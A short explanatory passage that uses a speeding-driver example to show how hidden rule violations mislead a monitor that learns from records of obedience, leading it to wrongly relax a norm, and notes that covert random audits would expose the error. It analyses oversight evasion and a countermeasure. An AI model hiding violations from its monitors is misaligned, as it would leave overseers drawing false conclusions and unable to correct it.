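Hidden violations would mislead a supervisor that learns from records of obedience. Suppose 50 of 100 drivers speed and the council raises the fine. Twenty stop speeding, 20 continue but avoid detection, and 10 continue openly. The monitor records a drop from 50 violations to 10, but 30 drivers still speed. It also logs the 20 hidden speeders as obedient, so if speeding causes jams, obedience will seem to reduce them less than it does. The supervisor could then conclude that the norm does not help and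 relax it. A separate check on a random sample of drivers would reveal the error, as long as the drivers could not tell when it was happening.
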